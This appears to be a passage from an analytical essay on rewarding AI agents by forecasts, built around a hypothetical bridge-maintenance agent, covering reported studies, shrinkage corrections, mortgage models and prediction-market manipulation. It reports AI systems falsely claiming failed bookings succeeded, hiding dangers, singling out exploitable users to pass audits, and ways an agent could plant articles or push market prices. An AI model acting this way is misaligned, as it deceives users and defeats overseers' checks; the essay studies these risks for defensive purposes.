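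A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would not be wrong on average, because they could allow for every trick. The forecaster in the signal-jamming model knows less, because the agent's actual gaming is hidden. Lang and colleagues also gave the training algorithm a correct model of what the rater believes. The agent then found the best behaviour in three of four small tests, one of them by luck.

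The theory assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened. It leaves out agents that report their own results, such as the bridge agent or an AI system that manages someone's savings and tells them that the savings are growing.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on simulated users' approval in several such situations (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one, the model tried to book a trip with software that always failed, which the user could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. When users asked about something harmful, such as whether to try smoking, it learned to leave out the dangers.

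The model had already received safety training and rarely behaved this way at first. It explored only through random variation in its answers, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This suggests that models can discover simple deceptions with little exploration, at least when the training environment rewards them.

In another experiment, on therapy-style conversations, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave the others appropriate advice, so a random audit would mostly find good conversations. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training and using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations. Both worked only partly, and the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The researchers had designed the environments to include exploitable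 users, so the results don't indicate how common such users are.

### AI forecasters and planted or slanted evidence

An AI forecaster can consult sources other than the agent's report, but this helps only if the agent can't influence those sources too. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, gave five models from 2026 a fabricated news article along with genuine ones. When a model's original forecast disagreed with the fabricated article, the model switched to the article's side in 82% of cases on stock questions and 74% on prediction-market questions. When the models repeated the stock forecasts without the fabricated article, 17% reversed.

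On the stock questions, a fabricated article changed 64% of decisions, while a genuine article in the same position changed 22%, so the effect was not just a reaction to having more to read. The models couldn't reliably tell fabricated articles from genuine ones. When shown articles one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated, they answered yes for 98% of the fabricated articles but also for 46% of the genuine ones.

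More thorough research made a forecaster more likely to find the planted article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions, and on stock questions the systems' own searches found the article in about 90% of runs. On political questions, the two systems reversed 63% and 74% of the forecasts that had disagreed with the article. Average accuracy hardly changed, because the articles sometimes pointed in the right direction. A bridge agent would always push the forecast the same way, so the errors it caused would not cancel out.

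Small models are also vulnerable. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used 500 questions with known answers and found that one fabricated article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line. Naming a major news agency as the publisher had no more effect than naming an obscure website. AI judges that score finished tasks have a related weakness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges were more likely to credit an agent with success when researchers rewrote the agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged.

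Genuine evidence can also mislead a forecaster if the selection is slanted. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) collected about 93,000 AI forecasts on 111 prediction markets about Ukraine. On questions about territory, English-language coverage and related material increased the models' average overestimate of the probability of Russian gains, relative to market prices, from 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points. When this material raised the forecast probability of a Russian gain, the change was in the wrong direction 64 to 72% of the time. A model that already had information about the outcomes made the same error about as often, which suggests that the error came from the sources.

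Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias but did not always make forecasts more accurate. A shift of 1.4 points is small compared with the effect of a fabricated article, but the bridge agent needs to raise its forecast by only two points, from 93% to 95%. Nobody had selected the Ukraine coverage to influence the models, whereas the bridge agent could choose which true inspection records to include.

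### When does simulated hindsight remove the incentive?

Liang and colleagues argue in *RLHS* that simulated outcomes can remove the incentive to mislead even if they are inaccurate. If the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, the chatbot can't make them more favourable by lying. Their results support this. When they used the chatbot's own, much smaller model as the simulator, true utility after PPO training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

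The argument requires P(s) to be independent of the conversation. This was easy to arrange in the experiments because the researchers could leave the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. They had also written the product descriptions, so they had a correct account of every product that did not depend on anything the chatbot said.

The city has no such account of its bridges. A simulator needs data on their present condition, and if the data come from the agent's report, P(s) becomes P(s | report). Suppose a hidden crack raises the true chance of a failure within ten years from 5% to 20%. If the agent leaves out the crack, all the bridges will survive in 95% of the simulated futures instead of 80%. Raters may trust a simulated future more than their own predictions because it looks like a record of what happened. The city could withhold the report from the simulator, but would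 then lose any information that only the agent has, unless independent inspectors could supply it.

A simulator that searches the web can lose its independence even if it never sees the report, because the agent might publish something that the simulator finds, as in the tests with planted articles. Training can also undermine independence if the agent and the simulator are the same model, because each update to the agent also changes the simulator unless the developers keep a fixed copy for the simulations.

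Hindsight also protects only the part of the outcome that the rater sees. A customer who learns that a television has 8K resolution may still hold false beliefs about its reliability, and if the simulation of the bridges stops after three years, the rater must predict the other seven. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N periods changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

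γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one period. The error shrinks as the simulation gets longer, but not always quickly. With γ = 0.95 a year and N = 3, the bound is still 81% of the largest possible difference between two futures. The proof also says nothing about errors in the simulated events. Even a fully independent simulator can overrate some plans, and an agent can profit from those errors by choosing such a plan and describing it honestly.

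## Can an agent gain by choosing actions the forecaster misjudges?

An agent can gain from a forecaster's mistakes without causing them. Every forecast contains some error, and an agent that picks the action with the highest forecast tends to pick one whose forecast is too high. The forecaster can correct for this if the agent chooses by the forecasts alone. This is much harder when the agent knows, or has learned in training, which kinds of action the forecaster overrates. American mortgage lenders were in that position before the 2008 financial crisis, and the models used to predict defaults did badly on the loans those lenders made.

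### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 100 maintenance plans are equally good, and a forecaster scores each one with a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The agent proposes the plan with the highest score. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the chosen plan's forecast will be too high by about that much on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

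The disappointment grows with the number of options, from an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options to about two with 30, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, because that option doesn't need a lucky error to be chosen. With three options whose true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and with a gap of two units it is 0.21. Those figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A mistake in their original simulation had put them at 0.22 and 0.05, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly as the gap widens than the 2006 article suggested.

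Real plans differ in quality. If the true values of the 100 plans also have a standard deviation of 1, the forecasts have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest forecast averages 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5. On average, half of that comes from the plan's true value and half from forecast error, so the true value of the chosen plan averages about 1.8. This is still better than a plan picked at random, which would average zero. But the agent collects about twice the reward its plan deserves, and a city that took the forecast literally would think its bridges much safer than they are.

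### Correcting the forecast by shrinking it

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the forecaster knew beforehand about options of that kind. If plans average zero, the corrected forecast is

corrected forecast = raw forecast × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_e that of the errors. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the average. Here both standard deviations are 1, so the forecaster halves each forecast. The top forecast falls from 3.5 to 1.8, which is what the chosen plan is worth on average, and the bias disappears however many plans the agent compares.

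Halving all the forecasts doesn't change their order, so the agent would choose the same plan. The order can change when some plans are harder to forecast than others. Suppose a routine plan has a raw forecast of 2 and an error with a standard deviation of 1, while a plan using an untested material has a raw forecast of 3 and an error with a standard deviation of 2. The corrected forecasts are 2 × 1/2 = 1 for the routine plan and 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 for the untested one. An agent rewarded on raw forecasts would choose the untested material. Over many such choices, it would increasingly favour the plans whose forecasts are least accurate.

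The correction also depends on knowing how much the plans' true values vary. If their standard deviation is 1 but the forecaster believes it is 2, the forecaster will multiply by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the top forecast will still be about 1.1 too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also finds that shrinkage leaves some bias when the prior assumptions fit badly, and considers a case with two independent estimates of each option. The agent could use one forecast to choose a plan, and the city could use the other, whose errors did not influence the choice, to judge it. In the example, this second forecast would average 1.8 without any correction. The check fails if both forecasters make the same mistakes, as two AI systems reading the same inspection records might.

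### When a few errors are very large

So far the errors have followed a normal distribution, in which very large errors are rare. If they instead follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much thicker tails, half are smaller than 1 in size but a few are enormous. With 100 plans, the median top forecast is then about 46, almost all of it error. The table shows the average results when the true values still have a standard deviation of 1 and the agent chooses by the raw forecast.

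| Plans compared | Top forecast, normal errors | True value of chosen plan, normal errors | True value of chosen plan, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0006 |

A wider search finds better plans when the forecast errors are normal, but when they are Cauchy it finds bigger mistakes, and the chosen plan is barely better than one picked at random. A forecaster who knew the errors had thick tails could still correct for them, but would have to treat a forecast of 46 as almost certainly a mistake and rank that plan below one with a forecast of 3.

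An agent can gain from rare large errors even when forecasts are limited to a scale from 0 to 100%. Suppose the forecaster is nearly right about most plans and never gives those more than 95%, but one plan in 1,000 gets 99% when its true chance of success is 60%. An agent that picks the plan with the highest forecast will choose one of these misjudged plans whenever it finds one. The chance of finding one is about 1% if it compares ten plans and about 99% if it compares 5,000. A forecaster that performs well in a small trial may therefore be a poor source of rewards in training, where the agent tries thousands of actions.

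### When the agent knows more than the forecaster

Shrinkage works because the corrected forecast equals the average true value of all plans with the same raw forecast. If an agent looks only at forecasts, the plans it chooses are representative of that group, but an agent with other information can choose plans whose true values are consistently above or below the average.

Suppose a forecaster gave each of 1,000 past plans a 95% chance that every bridge would survive ten years, and 950 of the plans succeeded, so the forecaster is well calibrated. But 100 of the plans neglected foundations that the river was undermining, and only 75 of those succeeded, compared with 875 of the other 900. The forecaster can't tell the two groups apart because its data don't cover the riverbed.

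The agent has river-flow records and knows which foundations are at risk. Underwater repairs are expensive and don't affect the forecast, so it spends the money on surfaces that inspectors see. This lifts the forecast from 93% to 95% on the same budget, and every plan it submits now neglects the foundations:

P(no failure | forecast of 95%) = 0.95 over all past plans

P(no failure | forecast of 95%, chosen by the agent) = 0.75

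The risk of a failure is five times the forecaster's estimate, even though the agent has described each plan truthfully. The agent doesn't need to understand rivers to choose such plans, because training reinforces any kind of plan that scores well.

A general correction removes only part of this gain. In the earlier example with normal errors, suppose the agent learns to find plans whose errors average +1 instead of zero. The top raw forecast rises by 1 and the halved forecast by 0.5, while the true value stays at 1.8. The forecaster could instead learn from experience that the agent's plans succeed 75% of the time and lower its forecast for each of them to 75%. That would restore calibration, but a plan that repaired the foundations would also get 75%, so the agent would still have no reason to propose one.

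Trained AI systems have exploited similar gaps. Williams and colleagues' chatbot singled out the users who would reward harmful encouragement, though what it told them also influenced them. Gross's bridge agent seemed to neglect repairs near the end of its simulation. It misled nobody, but its reward had a fixed cut-off and did not come from a forecaster's judgement.

### Mortgage lenders and the models that predicted defaults

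Larger-scale evidence comes from economists' studies of the American market in subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. A bank that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults. In the early 2000s, lenders increasingly sold their mortgages to investors, a practice called securitization. Investors priced the loans with the help of statistical models that predicted defaults from recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. The lender received the price immediately, so in effect it earned a forecast-based reward.

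Lenders can also learn things that don't appear in those records, such as that a borrower may soon lose their job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Finding out takes a loan officer's time. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue that lenders who planned to sell their loans had little reason to spend that time, and increasingly made loans that looked good on the reported data even if other information counted against the borrower. Among borrowers with the same credit score, those who got loans in 2006 were worse risks than those who got them in 1998.

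Rajan and colleagues reported in a 2009 working paper that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders were taking less notice of other information. They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common, and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the model's prediction was 7.8 percentage points too low. For loans issued in 2006, it was 25.5 points too low.

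Refitting the model with more recent loans helped, but a model that used every loan up to 2005 was still 15.1 points too low for 2006. Even that result overstates what a forecaster could have done at the time, because the researchers counted defaults over two years, and nobody in 2006 had two years of payments on a loan from 2005. Standard & Poor's, whose model investors relied on, raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, when the market was already collapsing.

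House prices also fell, which would have caused defaults whatever the lenders did. Rajan and colleagues made several checks to separate the two causes:

- When they told the model how house prices in each state would change over the following two years, about half of the error remained.
- The model was already too optimistic about loans issued between 2001 and 2004, before falling prices could have affected them.
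- From 2003 on, the errors were larger for loans with little documentation, where a lender's own enquiries matter most. Loans with full documentation were mostly in the same areas, so they should have suffered similar falls in house prices.
- For low-documentation loans issued in 1999 and 2000, a model fitted to the years before had an average error close to zero.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, give a reason to doubt that lenders' incentives fully explain why default predictions fail. They tested a standard statistical model and a machine-learning method using millions of mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016. Both could be very inaccurate on loans from years they hadn't been fitted to, including years after 2008, when the private securitization that Rajan and colleagues blame had almost vanished. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to economic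 changes that altered how credit scores and loan sizes related to later defaults.

The two explanations could both be right, since default models can fail when the economy changes and also because lenders choose the loans the models overrate. Kiefer and Mayock's results suggest that lenders' incentives may not account for all of the error that remained after the check on house prices, but they don't explain why the errors were worst where lenders' private information was most valuable. The bridge forecaster would face both problems.

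### Scoring rules built to withstand gaming

If general shrinkage is too blunt, a forecaster can put less weight on the particular signals that are easiest to game. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this on 1,557 people in Kenya who installed an app that recorded their phone use, much as lending apps there do to decide who gets credit. In some weeks the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income or some other characteristic. Participants could change the guess by actually making more calls or sending fewer texts, so the app's records would be accurate even though nobody's income had changed.

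The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour by paying them to change it. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people they called during the working day. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers also held focus groups to find the most effective tricks and then discussed them with the participants.

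For a single behaviour, the method works as follows. Let x be how much of it a person does naturally, y the payment they should get, and α + βx the payment the rule makes. An ordinary rule chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)²

As in the signal-jamming model, someone who earns β for each extra unit, at a cost that rises with the coefficient c, will add β/c units. The gaming-resistant rule allows for this in advance and minimises the average of

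(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

Deducting the expected gaming is not enough, because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. This makes easily changed behaviours poor evidence about anyone, so the gaming-resistant rule gives them less weight. When guessing income, for example, the ordinary rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent, while the gaming-resistant rule deducted about 0.1 cents.

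The table shows the typical difference between what each rule paid people and what it should have paid them, given their true characteristics. This is measured as the root mean squared error across all the characteristics tested.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Gaming-resistant rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. When people were shown the gaming-resistant rule instead, the error was only 9.3% higher than that of the undisclosed ordinary rule. The 51-cent difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant, but the result for income alone is not.

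The experiment supports the approach more than these particular rules. Phone use was a weak predictor of income to begin with, explaining about 3% of the differences. The behavioural model also overestimated the ordinary rule's error once people saw the rule, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64, although its prediction for the gaming-resistant rule was close.

Keeping the rule secret worked fairly well here. When participants knew only what the app was trying to guess, most of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When they could see the rule, about three-quarters of the changes went in the direction it rewarded. But participants had far less chance to learn a secret rule than an agent in training would, because each challenge lasted only a week and the researchers made sure nobody faced a secret rule for a characteristic after seeing a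 disclosed one.

A common alternative in industry is to keep refitting an ordinary rule to people's latest behaviour. In the researchers' simulations, this performed nearly as well as the gaming-resistant rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For guessing intelligence, it eventually did worse than never refitting the rule.

To use the new method on the bridges, the city would have to measure how easily an agent can change each of the forecaster's signals. It could have engineers or another AI system try to raise the forecast without making the bridges safer. Asking people how they would respond is less reliable. In their 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues test rules based on survey answers. By their model's predictions, these rules achieve about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income but none for intelligence. Even good measurements would cover only the tricks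 the testers had thought of. The Kenyan rules also relied on survey data about each participant's real income and other characteristics, collected before anyone had a reason to game the app. The city has records of past bridge failures, but they come from plans people wrote without trying to influence this forecaster, and they may contain few examples of what the agent will propose.

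## What does it cost to push a prediction market's price?

When the forecast is a market price, the agent can raise it by buying contracts, and a small push costs very little. Suppose the bridge contract trades at 93 cents and this price is correct. In a market of modest size, an agent that pushes the price to 95 cents loses about $38 on average. If the agent's reward rises with the price, some amount of pushing is profitable, however small the reward. But this assumes that nobody trades afterwards. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back, and whether they do depends on their resources and what they think the agent knows.

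### How the market maker sets the price

Theorists often study manipulation under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a type of automated market maker. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) derives it from an older way of paying individual forecasters. A forecaster who gives an event the probability p receives a fixed sum plus b × ln p if the event happens, or plus b × ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. Forecasters paid this way earn the most on average by stating what they believe.

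In the market version, anyone can replace the current probability p₀ with a new one, p. They receive the score for the new probability and pay the score for the old one, which leaves them with

b × ln(p/p₀) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not

To traders, this looks like an ordinary market in which each purchase raises the price a little. The larger the market's liquidity, b, the more contracts a trader has to buy to move the price by a cent. With b = $10,000, moving the price from 93 to 95 cents takes about 3,578 contracts, which cost $3,365. The buyer makes $213 if every bridge survives and loses the $3,365 if any fail.

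A sponsor has to subsidise this market maker, but the subsidy is limited. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the sponsor owes only the difference between the last score and the first. If the price starts at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $6,900 here, however many people trade.

### The expected loss from a push

If p₀ is the correct probability, a trader who moves the price to p has an expected loss of

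L = b × [p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from p₀, a standard measure of how badly one probability approximates another. It is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Chen, Gao and colleagues use the same formula in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* for what a trader gives up by misreporting. The table applies the formula to a market with b = $10,000.

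| Push | Expected loss as a multiple of b | Expected loss | Most the trader can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 51 cents | 0.0002 | $2 | $202 |
| 50 to 80 cents | 0.22 | $2,231 | $9,163 |
| 93 to 95 cents | 0.0038 | $38 | $3,365 |
| 93 to 99 cents | 0.078 | $781 | $19,459 |

Small pushes are cheap because the trader's loss grows roughly with the square of the distance the price is pushed. For a small push, the trader buys only a few contracts and overpays only slightly for each.

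The last column matters because traders usually have to put up the money they could lose. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, suggests holding a deposit until the outcome is known, which takes ten years for the bridges. If the deposit earns nothing and the agent could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, the lost interest on $3,365 is about $1,600, far more than the expected trading loss. A market that pays interest on deposits removes this cost.

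### How far a rewarded agent should push

Suppose the agent receives W × p, where p is the price when the city reads it. For example, if W is $10,000, each extra cent on the price is worth $100 to the agent. It should keep pushing until the next small rise in the price would add as much to its expected trading loss as to its reward. Differentiating L gives the condition

W/b = (p − p₀)/(p(1 − p))

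If W = b and p₀ = 0.5, this reduces to p² = 0.5, so the best target price is about 0.71. The agent gains 0.21b in reward and loses 0.09b in the market. In the bridge example, 95 cents is the best target when W is about 0.42b. With b = $10,000, the agent would then collect an extra $84 in reward and expect to lose $38 in the market.

The right-hand side of the condition is zero only when p = p₀, so for any W above zero the best target is above the correct price. A more liquid market reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. For small pushes, the best distance above p₀ is roughly (W/b) × p₀(1 − p₀), so doubling b halves it. But to make the two-cent push cost as much as a $100,000 repair, the city would need b to be about $27 million, and it could then lose over $18 million on a market that opened at 50 cents.

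The calculation leaves out trading fees, which would deter an agent with a very small W. It also assumes that a dollar lost in the market cancels a dollar of reward, which may not be true for an AI agent. If the agent trades with the city's money and its losses don't reduce its reward, only its budget limits how far it can push the price. With $10,000, it could push the price from 93 to 97.4 cents.

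The most doubtful assumption is that nobody trades after the push and before the city reads the price. A trader who knows the correct price can push the market back to it and expect to gain exactly what the manipulator expects to lose. After a push from 50 to 80 cents, the expected gain is $2,231, which might pay for some research. After a push from 93 to 95 cents, it is only $38, and the trader would have to deposit $213 to collect it, a return of about 1.6% a year over ten years.

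### Why a manipulator might make the price more accurate

When a manipulator loses money, someone else gains it, and this may attract traders who know more. Hanson and Oprea (2009) develop this idea in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, using the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) describes Kyle's market as a game with three kinds of player. Informed traders know something about what the contract is worth, noise traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the orders. The informed traders profit at the noise traders' expense.

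Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target and minds more and more as it moves away. The other participants don't know the target, but they know its average, so they can work out how much the manipulator will buy on average and discount that amount, much as the forecaster in the signal-jamming model deducted the expected gaming. The average target therefore has no effect on the price. The rest of the manipulator's buying is unpredictable and unrelated to the condition of the bridges, so it works like noise.

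More noise might seem bound to make the price worse. In Kyle's model it doesn't, because informed traders buy and sell more when there is more noise to hide their orders. Their profits rise too, so more people find it worth investigating. Consider a single round of trading in which n investigators have each paid to learn the contract's true value. Each has an expected profit of

σ_u σ_v/(√n × (n + 1))

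where σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise trading and σ_v that of the contract's value. The price then leaves 1/(n + 1) of the original variance in the value unexplained.

Suppose σ_u and σ_v are both 1 and an investigation costs 0.4. A lone investigator earns 0.5, but two would earn only 0.24 each, so just one person investigates and half the variance remains. If uncertainty about a manipulator doubles σ_u, two investigators earn 0.47 each, but three would earn only 0.29 each, so two people investigate. Only a third of the variance then remains, and the price is more accurate than it was without the manipulator.

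In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average, though he adds that even this is not guaranteed. He accepts that a particular purchase can still raise the price if other traders think the buyer may know something and can't tell how eager the buyer is to manipulate. Knowledge Problem's *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend* agrees about the longer run but notes that the possibility of manipulation puts an "implied asterisk" beside any given price.

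A forecast-based reward depends on each particular price rather than on the average. In Hanson and Oprea's model, an agent that buys more than the other traders expected still raises the price, and training would reinforce the purchase. An agent that buys exactly as much as they expected gains nothing, but it would lose if it stopped, as in signal jamming. The model suggests that a city could trust such a market's forecasts on average, but not that the agent would stop trying to manipulate them.

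### Traders with limited money

*Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, an early draft by Hanson and Oprea (2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. The blogger at Bayesian Investor called this unrealistic because a trader who dislikes risk will correct only part of a mispricing. A reply on the blog defended the assumption on the grounds that people stake little of their wealth in small markets. The blogger answered that people seem to dislike even small losses. The defense is plausible for a $213 deposit, but much less so if a well-funded agent has moved the price a long way and correcting it would take most of a trader's savings.

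Even a trader who doesn't mind risk can run out of money. Bayesian Investor complained that the betting exchange Tradesports required traders to have enough cash to cover every order they submitted, including orders unlikely to be filled. Such a rule discourages people from leaving standing offers that would absorb a manipulator's trades. In laboratory experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that determined manipulators with enough money could stop a market from producing informative prices.

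*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) tests how much money it takes to move a price by simulating an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one very large one, known as a whale. Over 100 rounds, the election's expected result drifted at random. The ordinary traders received noisy readings of it, updated their beliefs and placed orders that suited their budgets and attitudes to risk. The price rose when traders wanted to buy more than they wanted to sell. The whale valued the contract at 60 cents, about 10 cents too high, and never updated that estimate. The researchers varied the whale's share of the money and ran 100 simulations for each share.

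The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error, which is 67 times the budget of an average trader. Well-informed traders profited from its presence, as Hanson and Oprea's argument would lead one to expect. A simplified version of the model shows where the error comes from. Each trader's order is roughly proportional to their budget and to the gap between their valuation and the price. The price therefore settles at the average valuation, weighted by budget, and

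price error = ρ × (whale's valuation − true value)

where ρ is the whale's share of the money. A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation 10 cents too high raises the price by 4 cents.

The bridge agent is trying to raise the price by only 2 cents. If it traded as though a failure were almost impossible, its valuation would be 7 cents above the true 93, and it would need to hold 2/7, or about 29%, of all the money in the market. That would be a huge sum in a presidential election market, but few people are likely to bet on one city's bridges. If the other traders had committed $50,000 in total, the agent would need $20,000.

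Smart and colleagues also found that the other traders' habits affect how quickly the price recovers. In one set of simulations, a whale held 30% of the money, and the other traders varied in how much weight they gave the market price when forming their beliefs. Small or moderate weights made little difference, but when traders relied on the price entirely, it swung back and forth and the error faded more slowly. Traders who were slow to revise their beliefs also prolonged the distortion.

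The 40% figure is specific to this design. The market matched buyers with sellers and had no automated market maker, and traders ignored the effect of their own orders on the price. The whale was also simply mistaken and received nothing for moving the price, so the simulation can't show how much a rewarded agent would spend.

### Patient manipulators

Someone apparently tried to manipulate Tradesports' contract on George W. Bush's re-election by quickly driving the price from 55 down to 10. The price recovered, but the blogger Bayesian Investor warned in 2004 against taking much comfort from that, because an experienced trader would have been more patient and spent the money more effectively.

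Under the logarithmic rule, if nobody else is trading, ten small pushes cost the same in total as one large push, because the scores in between cancel out. When others are trading, small pushes help the agent because they give those traders less reason to investigate. Pushing the price from 93 to 94 cents leaves them an expected profit of only $8, compared with $38 for a push to 95. A patient agent could also wait until shortly before the city reads the price. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) found evidence that a well-funded trader made a sustained and modestly successful attempt to manipulate prices on the Intrade exchange in 2012.

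### Manipulators who look like insiders

Traders who see the price jump may reasonably conclude that the buyer knows something, and leave the price where it is or push it further. A commenter on Overcoming Bias raised the reverse problem, asking how someone with real inside information can show that they aren't a manipulator if traders learn to ignore manipulators.

Chen and colleagues answer this question for a market with two traders and a logarithmic scoring rule. The first trader has private information and gains from a high final price. The second trader knows this, also has some information, and trades last. In the bridge example, the agent is the first trader, and its news about the bridges is either good or bad.

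In one numerical case, with b = 1 and a reward equal to the final price, the event has a 64% chance if the first trader's news is good and a 54% chance if it is bad. The final price is 0.1 higher if the second trader believes the news is good. A first trader with bad news could therefore move the price to 0.64, losing 0.021 in the market but gaining 0.1 in reward. The second trader can work this out, and so can't conclude from a price of 0.64 that the news is good.

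An agent with good news can still prove it by pushing the price higher than its information justifies, to about 0.75. This costs the agent only 0.03 on average, because it has good reason to expect the contracts to pay out. For an agent with bad news, the same push costs 0.1, which is the most it could gain if the second trader believed it. The second trader can therefore treat a price of 0.75 as proof of good news, and it then moves the price to the correct value given what both traders know. Chen and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers take courses that less able workers would not find worthwhile, purely to show employers that they are able.

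In this equilibrium the incentive to manipulate costs the honest agent money but leaves the final price accurate. Such an equilibrium always exists when the two traders' information is independent. It can fail to exist when an agent with bad news has much more to gain from being believed than one with good news. Even when it exists, other equilibria may exist too, in which the agent sometimes makes the same trade whatever its news, so the second trader learns less or nothing. Chen and colleagues give reasons to expect the informative equilibrium, for instance that it lets the agent be believed at the lowest cost, but can't rule out the others.

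The result also depends on the second trader knowing that the agent has an outside incentive. An agent with good news and no outside incentive would move the price to 0.64. If the second trader doesn't know whether the agent has an incentive, an agent with bad news and a large one can make the same trade. Chen and colleagues prove that in no equilibrium can the second trader then always tell the two apart, so some information is lost even if everyone knows the exact probability of the incentive.

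Uncertainty about the manipulator's motives therefore does harm here, whereas in Hanson and Oprea's model it can help. The results differ because Hanson and Oprea let the other traders pay to become better informed, while Chen and colleagues' second trader has no way to check the agent's news. A market on the bridges could resemble either model. If the important facts are in public inspection records, a manipulative agent gives outsiders a reason to read them. If only the agent has the readings from a cracked girder, outsiders can only guess at them from its trades.

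The city could make the agent's incentive known by publishing its reward and identifying its account. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, also suggests identifying traders, so that some can earn a reputation for accuracy. Identifying accounts wouldn't help if the agent could trade through someone else. The agent also plans the maintenance, so it may be able to affect the outcome it is betting on. Chakraborty and Das (2014) model this complication separately in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*.

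Chen and colleagues' agent has to persuade the second trader because that trader moves last. If the agent could trade last, just before the city read the price, it wouldn't have to persuade anyone and would pay only the expected loss under the scoring rule, which was $38 for the bridges.

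## Do paid manipulators distort prices in laboratory markets?

Whether paid manipulators distort prices in the laboratory depends largely on how researchers pay them. Prices stay about as accurate as before when manipulators bear their own trading losses and the bonus for manipulating is modest. Prices become much less accurate when the bonus is very large or manipulators don't bear their losses, and people who rely on those prices sometimes do worse than if they had ignored the market.

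Researchers can measure the error in a laboratory market's price directly because they choose the contract's true value and what each trader knows about it, whereas nobody knows what the price ought to be in a real market. Most of these experiments use a double auction, in which traders post bids (offers to buy) and asks (offers to sell), and a trade happens when someone accepts one. The traders are mostly students, who trade in rounds of a few minutes and earn points that the researchers usually exchange for cash.

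### Manipulators who bear their own losses

In the first such experiment, which Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran in 2006, prices were as accurate with paid manipulators as without them. Twelve people traded a share that was worth one of three amounts. Half were told one of the two wrong amounts and half were told the other, so the group had enough information to work out the value, although no individual did. In the manipulation treatment, six of the traders also received a payment that rose with the median price of the round. They bid higher, but the other six knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price and adjusted the offers they would accept.

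The manipulators kept their ordinary trading profits and losses, so pushing the price cost them money. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) also point out that each manipulator had a reason to leave the work to the others. If five of them pushed the price up, the sixth got the same bonus without helping.

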